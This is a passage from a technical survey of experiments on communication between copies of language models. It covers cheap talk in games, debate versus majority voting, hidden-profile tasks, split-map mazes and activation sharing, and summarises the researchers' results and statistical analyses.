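| 4 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes one token gets back only 0.4, so each player gains by letting the others contribute. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. A message channel can therefore increase cooperation and still leave the group worse off. At a multiplier of 4, the contributor gets the whole token back, so players no longer gain by withholding it.

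### Messages that stop copies from switching together

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied pairs of players running four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The pairs played 19,200 runs, each consisting of ten rounds of one of four games. In half the runs, each player sent one sentence before every round. Lorè and colleagues measured how often a player changed its action from one round to the next.

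Without messages, players switched actions 63.8% of the time, more often than if they had flipped a coin each round. Many pairs of Qwen copies switched every round, often together. This happened even in a game called Harmony, where one action is better whatever the other player does. Both Qwen copies switched every round in 591 of 600 pairs, and in nearly three quarters of these they chose the better action together in one round and the worse one together in the next. Such a pair averages 2.5 points per player per round, half of the 5 it could have had.

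With messages, the switching rate fell to 18.9%. Lorè and colleagues compared all 96 combinations of model, game and description of the situation. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 combinations and increased it in five, and those five all described the game as a social or team situation. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, compared with 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Average payoffs rose in all four games.

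In Harmony, the best action doesn't depend on what the other player will do, so these gains can't come from learning that. The sentences must have changed how the models chose, for example by drawing their attention to mutual benefit. A message can therefore be redundant in Shannon's sense and still improve a copy's choice, just as a redundant conclusion can save a copy the work of reaching it.

To separate these possibilities, Lorè and colleagues replayed earlier games with altered messages. They replaced the partner's sentence with unrelated text, or presented a player's own sentence as its partner's. In Qwen, the messages made each choice less random and its probability more stable between rounds. Lorè and colleagues then found a direction in the internal states of Qwen and Falcon that distinguishes messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. When they removed this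 direction during the prisoner's dilemma, the players switched choices more often. The content of the messages therefore had some effect on these two models, beyond the presence of text.

### False labels

Agents usually learn which model their partners run from a prompt or a message, and this information can be wrong. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such errors in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from three to five open-weight models, so each group contained several copies of each model. In one task, the group had to elect a leader within 20 rounds. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two others. A candidate needed at least 75% of the votes to win, and no agent benefited from electing a copy of itself.

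Some groups saw no model names, some saw the true names and some saw shuffled names. Del Giudice and colleagues then looked for clusters of agents that tended to follow each other's votes. They scored how closely the clusters matched the names, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). For groups that saw no names, they compared the clusters with the models the agents ran.

| Names that agents saw | Electing a leader | Voting to remove agents |
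|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

When the agents were given false names, they formed groups around those names. Replacing the names with colours had a similar effect. Without names, real copies showed almost no tendency to side with each other, although they had the same weights and could read each other's messages. A copy's behaviour towards its partners thus depended far more on what its prompt called them than on whether they really were copies.

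The names also made agreement harder. Groups that didn't see them succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 81% for groups that did. The groups that saw names also took about 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens to decide. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents and keeping them in the software that manages the group.

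## Experiments in which copies discuss the same question

Suppose five copies all have the whole booking program, and each has to say which function contains the bug. Unlike the players in the games, they have nothing to coordinate, and they have no private evidence to report, so a discussion can help only by making up for their limited computation. It is worth having only if it works better than using the same computation for more independent answers or longer reasoning.

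### Debate and voting

In a typical debate, each copy first answers alone, at a temperature above 0 so that the answers can differ. It then reads the other copies' answers and answers again. After one or more such rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer. A majority vote over samples is the same procedure without the discussion.

Researchers have often compared debates with a single answer from one copy. This is a weak test, because five copies that each answer once and then debate for two rounds write 15 answers. A better baseline is a vote among the five first answers, which the debate has to produce anyway. If the vote does as well as the debate, the discussion didn't help. If the debate does better, the extra computation may still be the reason, so showing that discussion helps requires a baseline that uses at least as many tokens.

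In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and five of Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and judging AI replies. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
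| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central copy | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting performed best for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. When a central copy combined the others' answers, the result was worse than that of a single copy working alone.

Much of Qwen's gap between voting and two-round debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99%, a single copy 81% and two rounds of debate 76%. Without that benchmark, Qwen's averages for the two methods are less than half a point apart. For Llama, voting is still about 2.5 points ahead.

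Choi and colleagues also tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on two of the benchmarks, and voting again did at least as well as every form of debate. When the copies had personas such as "doctor" and "programmer", two rounds of debate scored slightly higher than voting in medicine, at 84% against 82%. With a similar set of personas for school maths, debate scored 80% and voting 94%.

### Why a debate can leave average accuracy unchanged

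Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of a debating copy. The copy has a positive weight for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When the copy reads an answer, including its own previous one, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Let S be the copy's total weight and p its probability of answering correctly, so that the right answer has weight pS. The copy now reads N answers. If their writers are on average as likely to be right as the reader, the expected number of right answers is pN. The reader's expected probability of being right after the round is therefore

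(pS + pN)/(S + N) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a copy has weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p is 60%, and it reads five answers. If four are right, p rises to 70%, and if two are right, it falls to 50%. On average three are right, which leaves p at 60%.

The theorem assumes that readers and writers are equally accurate, a condition exact copies easily meet. Its stronger assumption is that a copy only counts answers and doesn't check the arguments, so a sound argument persuades it no more than a bad one. Whether real models debate this way has to be tested. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

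An ideal reader wouldn't change its beliefs at all, but the copies in this model treat samples from their own probabilities as new evidence. Their beliefs therefore drift at random, towards the truth in some debates and away from it in others.

Even if the average copy stays equally accurate, the vote at the end can get worse. Voting works because independent answers contain different errors, and copies that have read each other's answers tend to make the same ones. If the correlation between the answers of K copies is ρ, their vote is worth roughly

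K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, five copies count as only 1.7. If five copies that are each right 60% of the time always agree, their majority is right only 60% of the time too, instead of the 68% that independent answers reach.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses a second model, in which reading can change average accuracy. In each round, a wrong copy becomes right with probability u and a right copy becomes wrong with probability v. Accuracy then moves towards

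p* = u/(u + v).

With u = 30% and v = 10%, p* is 75%. Copies that start at 60% accuracy improve to 66% after one round, while copies that start at 90% fall to 84%. In this model, the same rates of persuasion raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

A copy can change its answer without being persuaded. If it is right 60% of the time and answers again without reading anything, it will switch some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. An experimenter has to subtract these changes before attributing the rest to the discussion.

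### One agent with the whole budget

Besides collecting more answers, another alternative to a discussion is to let a single copy think for longer. By the data processing inequality, a perfect reader of the full context gains nothing from messages made from it. Tran and Kiela tested whether this holds for real models by giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent could use the whole limit, while a team had to divide it among its members.

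The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require chaining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and two of the five team designs. In the debate, two copies answered the question and criticised each other's answers before an aggregator chose the final answer. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, and each worker passed its result to the next.

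| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

At 100 tokens, the models could not produce useful reasoning under either arrangement. Tran and Kiela report that from 500 tokens upwards, a single agent always scored highest or statistically tied for highest. Their standard for a tie is generous, since it only requires the 95% intervals of the two scores to overlap.

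Debate did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models. On MuSiQue it beat the plain single agent at every budget of 500 tokens or more, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000. Part of this lead may come from debate using more computation under the same limit. Gemini models often stop thinking long before they reach their limit, so a team that makes several calls can use more of it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 217 to 286 tokens of visible thought as a single agent, depending on which of the systems answered the question correctly, and about twice as many in the sequential team. When Tran and Kiela asked the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent to analyse the question at more length first, its score at 5,000 tokens rose to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap with debate.

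Working in a team also changed which questions the models got right. In the same test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 questions right that the sequential team missed, and the team got 72 right that the single agent missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question. This helped when the single agent had given up too early, but at other times the team strayed from the question.

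Tran and Kiela then damaged the text that Qwen3 had to read. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones or by a mask symbol, the single agent still led, but at 70% the sequential team overtook it. Deleting tokens gave the team no lasting advantage, and adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic left the single agent ahead throughout.

As they describe the test, both systems read the same damaged text. The team's messages therefore couldn't have supplied anything missing from that text, so the team must have made better use of what was left. This exception seems narrow because most working contexts contain far less than 70% noise, although a very long and messy log might come closer to that level.

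### Nine studies against stronger baselines

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine published studies, including the two experiments above. The audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations, including designs other than debate, and sorts the comparisons by the baseline used. Negative numbers in the table mean the multi-agent system scored lower than the baseline.

| Baseline | Comparisons | Average difference |
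|---|---|---|
| One answer from one agent | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several independent samples | 360 | −5.1 points |
| A single agent with a matched resource | 114 | −1.2 points |
| The last two together | 474 | −4.2 points |

The multi-agent system did not do better in 74% of the 474 comparisons with samples or matched resources. The result often depended on the strength of the baseline. Of 123 multi-agent results that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat several samples. Only 15 of those 53 leads over a single answer had clearly exceeded chance.

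The deficit is smaller when resources are matched, but that row includes only two studies, Tran and Kiela's and one by Kim and colleagues on coding tasks with a shared limit on the number of steps. All eight studies that used samples or matched resources had a negative average. The ninth, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, found a gain of 2 points from two configurations.

A statistical model that allows for differences between the studies estimates the effect as −0.195 in log odds, enough to lower an accuracy of 70% to about 66%. But the results vary so much that the expected range for a new study runs from −0.515 to +0.125, so a new study could well find a benefit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies by hand, and six of the nine were designed as sceptical audits, so the average describes these nine studies and doesn't estimate how often multi-agent systems help in general.

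### Debate with relevant and irrelevant messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared his own debate with a vote among separate answers that used the same number of tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds on each of 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The debate used 19,571 tokens per question, as many as about 22 separate answers.

The debate was right 56.7% of the time, 1.5 points below the vote. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better, but it makes a large advantage for debate unlikely. The vote was at a disadvantage because it had only 16 answers and so used less compute than the debate. When the vote used a later set of 24 answers, the debate scored 2.6 points lower, and the interval again included zero. A vote among the debaters' own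 first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the debate and scored 0.8 points lower, well within the margin of error.

A placebo version of the debate replaced each message with text about a different question, cut or repeated to match the message's length. Copies that read this text were right 55.0% of the time, only 1.7 points less than copies that read the real messages. Most of the debaters' accuracy therefore didn't depend on the content of the discussion.

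The discussion had a clearer effect on agreement. After the debate, all five copies gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness will be misled far more often if the copies have talked first. A developer who wants to use agreement as a warning signal should record the first answers before the copies exchange any messages.

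### A control with split evidence

A possible objection is that debate cannot help copies that have the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore added a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling its members' facts. Five copies had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a decoy. Six further criteria favoured the right candidate, and each copy saw two of these.

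| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | None |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among five copies | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

The debate scored 17 points higher than a vote that used nearly the same amount of compute, but the debaters still did worse than guessing. The vote is a very weak baseline here because each copy sees more evidence for the decoy than for the right candidate, so adding voters makes the decoy more likely to win.

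Copies that read each other's real messages also did worse than copies that read irrelevant ones. In further runs, 79% of the first answers named the decoy. When a copy and its four partners had all named it, the copy gave it up only 4% of the time after reading their real messages, but 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. The irrelevant text seems to have made the copies drop their first answers and choose more or less at random, which gave better results than agreeing on the decoy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the version with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens.

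The copies had useful facts to exchange but mostly failed to mention them. Every copy stated all of its private criteria in only 6% of the questions. A single copy that saw all the evidence was nearly always right, so the evidence wasn't too hard to understand. In a smaller trial with DeepSeek-R1 14B, 94% of the text was private reasoning that the other copies couldn't read. That group never found the right candidate, although a single copy with all the evidence always did.

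### When debate helps

A 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues seems to contradict the martingale result. They treat an answer as evidence about an underlying concept. If at least one first answer fits the true concept better than any false one, then under some further conditions a debate beats a vote among the first answers. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible, because Hu's describes debates in which a correct answer influences its readers more than a wrong one does, while Choi's martingale result describes debates in which all answers have equal influence.

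Yoa and colleagues therefore let a leading copy answer alone and bring in a second copy only when the leader seems unsure, judging by the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. If the probability of the least likely token falls below a threshold, or the probabilities at any point are spread too evenly across possible tokens, the second copy challenges the answer and the leader revises it. They report that this matches the accuracy of a multi-agent system while using only slightly more tokens than a single agent. In terms of the threshold p*, their rule avoids debate on questions where a copy is probably already right and has more to lose than to gain.

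#### Better critics

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend Choi's model by letting each copy check the arguments it reads. Let δ be the extra weight that this check gives to the right answer, compared with what the copy's present odds would give it. The expected gain in a round is then

δ/(S + C),

where S is the copy's total weight before the round and C is the weight that the round adds. If the checks are no better than the copy's existing opinion, δ is zero and the martingale returns. If δ is positive, accuracy rises, but S grows with every round, so each gain is smaller than the last. The copies also become more alike as they read the same messages. Together these effects can make accuracy peak after a round or two and then fall.

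To raise δ, Liu and colleagues trained models on their own disagreements. A model answers a maths problem several times, reads a pair of those answers and answers again, and the training rewards correct answers in both rounds. The version that usually worked best pairs the most common answer with the second most common. Before this training, one round of debate changed the average score on four maths benchmarks by −0.6 to +0.8 points compared with a vote among the five first answers. After training, it added 1.7 to 4.9 points.

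| Model after training | Vote among five | One round of debate | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test of the same trained models without debate, in which they voted using 32 answers per question on three benchmarks and four on the other. These scores were higher than the debate scores for every model. When five copies answer, read each other's answers and answer again, they write only ten answers, but they use as many tokens as up to 30 answers if reading counts in full. The 32-answer vote therefore roughly matches the debate in total tokens but requires the models to write many more. The training made the models better at debating, but these results don't show that debate is the best use of their computation.

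#### Confidence and variety

When copies report how confident they are, the other copies have a reason to give some answers more weight than others. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each copy attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. Models tend to overstate their confidence, so part of the training reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence when the answer is right, and of one minus that confidence when it is wrong. A model maximizes this part of the reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. The training also rewards correct answers given after the copies have seen each other's scores, which teaches them to use the scores as well as report them.

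Zhu and colleagues also start the debate with a more varied set of answers. They draw more samples than they need and keep the ones that differ most, so the right answer is more likely to be among them. This loses information, because how often an answer appears is a clue to whether it is right. If seven of ten samples give the answer "storage" and the others name three different functions, a varied set of five contains "storage" only twice. Their proof that variety helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises. They report that their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six question-answering benchmarks.

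Choi and colleagues tried two simpler changes. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, a copy adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Each change raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds to 76.3%, recovering most of the accuracy lost to debating but falling short of the 76.9% from a plain vote. They also let copies keep any answer that the answer key marked as correct, which raised the average above 82%, but no real system has the answer key.

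#### Outside checks

When copies discuss a program, they can run tests, which work almost like an answer key. Suppose the earlier copies, with u = 30% and v = 10%, use a test that accepts 90% of changes to a right answer but only 10% of changes to a wrong one. Then u falls to 27% and v to 1%, and the accuracy that the debate moves towards rises from 75% to 96%. Copies that start at 90% accuracy now become more accurate after a round instead of less.

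This doesn't prove that discussion is necessary, because independent copies can use the test too. If the test were perfect and each copy were right 60% of the time, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of five independent answers would pass. For a fair comparison, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends giving the same test to the copies that discuss and the copies that don't. In an exploratory trial with 80 Python tasks, copies held different evidence and could verify their work. They scored 8.7 points higher with real messages than with irrelevant ones, but the interval ranged from -1.3 to 18.8 points.

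### From small models to the frontier

The theorem that copies with identical evidence have no information to exchange holds for a model of any size, but the measured losses and gains may not. Most of these measurements come from models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that his results may not hold for frontier models. The strongest model in these experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025.

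A more capable model may be a better critic, which would make δ larger and debate more useful. Debate's lead on Gemini 2.5 Pro is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because of the uneven use of thinking tokens. A more capable model also gets more questions right by itself, so a debate has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. According to *PACE*, Kim and colleagues found that on tasks with tools, the benefit of adding agents levelled off once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

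Tran and Kiela tested whether their results changed with model capability by running several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue without a limit on thinking. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, both the single agent and the sequential team scored higher with newer, stronger models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. They didn't include debate in this comparison, although it had been the better of the two team designs on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

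## Experiments in which copies hold different facts or roles

If A has only the storage code and B only the printing code, neither can find the double correction alone, but one exchange of messages is enough for two ideal readers. Real copies may get only part of that benefit. To measure how much they get, researchers can test the same model in silence, after a discussion, and with all the facts in one context. The share of the possible gain that talking achieves is

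g = (talking − silent)/(all facts − silent).

If accuracy is 10% in silence, 40% after talking and 70% with all the facts, g is 50%.

### A task with a hidden profile

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden profiles in 1985 to study how groups pool what their members know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the idea for language models in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

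In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels ready and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Leader | Private fact |
|---|---|
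| 1 | The river is just below the bridge to West City |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach by the driveway. Each private fact seems fairly unimportant without the other fact in its pair, much like a single bit in the earlier exclusive-or example.

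The agents don't know that their information differs. A copy that assumes the others have read the same text should expect its reports to be redundant, so it has little reason to mention the one fact the group needs from it.

Shared facts also have more chances to come up. Suppose each of the four agents mentions any given fact it knows with probability 0.3, independently of the others. At least one agent then mentions a particular shared fact with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, but a particular private fact comes up only 30% of the time. All four private facts come up with probability 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Even if agents mention each fact 80% of the time, all four private facts come up only 41% of the time.

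### Accuracy before and after discussion

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. The agents in each group ran the same model. They voted, discussed the question in messages of one or two sentences, and voted again. Accuracy is the share of agents that chose the right option. Groups of four people also did three of the tasks.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts from the start | Share of gain, g |
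|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2–21.7% (range) | 30.1% | 80.7% | 14–30% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. After discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 39.4%, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 75 percentage points less accurate after discussion than when it had all the facts, so a model that was good at using a full set of evidence was not necessarily good at collecting it. However, the newest models tested date from 2025, and people would not normally run GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on a hard problem.

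The way the tasks were chosen exaggerates part of the gap. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and a task entered the benchmark only if GPT-4.1 scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with split facts before discussion. The selected tasks therefore left a lot of room for improvement, at least for this model. Accuracy after discussion was not a selection criterion.

### Where the facts get lost

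A copy may fail to disclose a fact, or the others may misunderstand it or give it too little weight. To find out which happens, Li and colleagues varied the discussions between copies of GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds of discussion to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Telling the copies that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still far below the 73.3% they reached with all the facts.

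Further tests used 18 tasks. In one version, the software attached everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, a "secretary" agent summarised what the others had said after each round, without adding any facts. A third version had two rounds in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted.

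| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Facts and objections first, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses every fact | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the copies can use the facts once they have them, and that they fail because they don't disclose enough of them. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 well but Gemini 2.5 Flash less well, because with Gemini the secretary, who only repeated what the agents had already said, produced two thirds of the improvement that full disclosure did. Either many facts had come up in the ordinary discussions without changing the votes, or the summaries made the agents notice what was missing and add it.

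Full disclosure also has the advantage that agents receive the facts before any of them has named a favourite. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's control with split evidence, copies that had all named the decoy almost never gave it up after reading each other's messages. The software's disclosures were also exempt from the limit of one or two sentences, which may explain part of the loss.

The ordinary discussions did unusually badly on these 18 tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on them, compared with 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 tasks for groups of four. So a developer shouldn't expect the third version to improve every discussion by 76 points, although it clearly helped all three models Li and colleagues tried it on.

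Talking helped larger groups less. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven. Some decline is to be expected, since members of larger groups have to share more private facts. But the decline was uneven, and each size above four was tested on only five tasks.

### Whom to ask and when to stop

A developer can also let software direct the discussion. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe a controller that decides after each message what the group needs next. Every agent first states a probability for each option. The controller then computes six numbers, which cover the group's uncertainty, the disagreement between agents, the repetition and the new evidence in the last message, the length of the discussion, and whether the group has become confident too early. The number for early confidence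 is

P = p*(1 − G),

where p* is the average probability of the leading option and G, between 0 and 1, rates the new evidence in the last message. It counts only if p* is above 0.7, G is below 0.3 and the discussion has only just begun. If the four village leaders give East Town 80% after a message with a G of 0.1, P is 0.72, and the controller has good reason to challenge the group.

The controller can prompt an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or supply facts. It sends the first two kinds of prompt to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average. It sends requests for facts to the agent that has written the fewest messages, because that agent is the most likely to have facts it hasn't shared. Some versions of the controller can also end the discussion and call a vote.

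Before a request takes effect, the software tries every possible request in a separate branch of the discussion. It scores each branch with a weighted sum of the six numbers. The "regret" of a request is how far its score falls short of the best one. From n earlier discussions, Babu and colleagues set a limit for each round, equal to the k-th smallest regret in that round, with

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

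With 99 earlier discussions and α = 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest regret. In a new discussion of the same kind, the controller's choice stays within the limit at least 90% of the time. If the choice exceeds the limit, the software sends the best request instead.

This guarantee is limited because it concerns the controller's own score, which Babu and colleagues say is no substitute for a correct answer. The software also has to try every request to calculate the regret, so it could just send the best one each time. The abandoned branches use computation that isn't reflected in the length of the discussion.

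Babu and colleagues tested 12 models on HiddenBench-style tasks and report that the controller led to more accurate answers and more efficient communication than fixed turns or free discussion. Sometimes the group did better than agents that each had all the evidence. Since the group can't have had more facts, those agents must have left some of the evidence unused, and the challenges and questions presumably led the group to think about it harder.

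### Half a map each

Copies can disclose their facts and still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes under three conditions. The model had the whole map, two half-filled maps that together made up the whole, or one half-filled map while a copy had the other. The copies could write whatever they liked to each other but had to agree on every move.

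The condition with two half-filled maps in one context matters most, because it separates the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of talking about them. The score for each run is

(a − b)/a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go at the last valid position. Stopping two steps short on a route of eight steps scores 0.75.

Half the models solved nearly every maze when given the whole map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-filled maps. Almost all did worse when they had to work with a copy, and the drop was largest for small models that companies had distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them). GPT-5, however, did almost as well with a copy as alone, even on ten-by-ten mazes, and Davidson and colleagues attribute its few failures on the small mazes to the grading software. Splitting a task between copies therefore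 does not have to reduce performance, at least for tasks this simple.

Copies with identical weights can misread each other. In one failure, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted either copy to the mistake. Shared weights give two copies the same habits in the same context, but here the contexts differed, because one copy was describing its map and the other was interpreting a message.

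Stronger models avoided this by settling such questions first. In its opening message, o3 described its half of the map, defined the coordinates and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. Many small models never shared their maps and instead asked about individual squares as they went.

Davidson and colleagues had language models label the conversations of 53 pairings. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for the others. Planning ahead was associated with better results only when the agents had also shared and combined their maps. These are correlations, and stronger models both plan ahead and combine maps more often, although the analysis tried to account for differences in model strength.

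Pairs of identical models had 40% lower odds of any disagreement than mixed pairs, but when they did disagree, it was about the same kinds of things. Less disagreement doesn't always mean better work, since Claude Sonnet 4 did better with some other models than with its own copy. Two copies of it sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one. In other runs they split up to explore separately, which the instructions arguably allowed but the grading software could not score.

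Copies of a weaker model did substantially better when o3 wrote the opening message and one of the copies then took its place. When it wrote that message, o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't have given away the route. The more the weaker copies had already written, the less it helped to bring o3 in later. A developer could probably get some of this benefit more cheaply by defining the coordinates in both prompts.

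### Acting on a partner's private information

In the mazes, each copy needs many facts from the other, but in other tasks one bit can be enough. In *GenCoord* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026), two agents work together in the building game Minecraft. Agent A sees an order for a crafting table, and agent B sees which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, and the finished table if A has to make it.

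Without a message, A can only guess. If both cases are equally likely and A hands over planks with probability r, the pair succeeds with probability

½r + ½(1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is.

In Zhu and colleagues' system, a message proposes a division of work by listing, in a very compact notation, the steps the sender will take and the steps it requests from its partner. The partner can accept or make a counteroffer, such as "craft the table before you hand it over". If the request is complete, fixed rules can carry out the receiver's part without running the model again. The system therefore tests how little copies need to write more than how well they understand each other.

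The copies need to write very little. Small trained models with 0.8 billion weights succeeded as often with this notation as with free text, but exchanged 93% less text and reached agreement in 68% less time (comparing medians). Messages with the same content in JSON, a common data format with longer labels, took almost as long as free text, so the saving came mainly from the shorter messages and much less from their structure. A larger DeepSeek model completed nearly all the tasks with either method, but produced 2.8 times as many tokens with free text.

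Zhu and colleagues check separately whether the agents did what they agreed to do and whether they completed the original task. For example, if the rules require A to make the table but A and B agree that B will make it, both can do what they agreed and still fail the task.

### Passing internal states

All these copies turn what they know into words, which the receiving copy has to turn back into internal states. Copies with the same weights can skip this step. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) let two identical Llama models communicate through activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token as text passes through its layers.

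In one game, A receives the sentence "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and B has to name the country Alice is in. A processes its sentence up to layer 26. The software then replaces the activation of B's last token at that layer with the activation of A's last token, and B continues as usual. In the other game, A receives news about three companies and B has to choose the best investment.

| Model and game | Silence | Text message | Activation | One copy with both prompts |
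|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, countries | 0% | 69.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, countries | 2.0% | 77.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, investments | 38.6% | 74.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, investments | 54.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% | 100% |

Sending text achieved 58% to 89% of the possible gain, and sending activations achieved 84% to 96%. Sending activations also takes less computation, because A doesn't have to write anything.

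The comparison somewhat favours activations, because Ramesh and Li found that layer 26 worked well by trying many layers on these same two games. The facts were also short enough for the activation of one token to hold most of what B needed. It is unclear whether one token's activation could hold the relevant parts of a long file.

Shared weights help because the same numbers at the same layer represent roughly the same thing in both copies. They may not be necessary, since in other tests the method often worked between different models without any translation. Between identical models, adding or averaging A's and B's activations did worse than replacing B's with A's in all four tests, perhaps because it produces activations outside the range that B normally handles.

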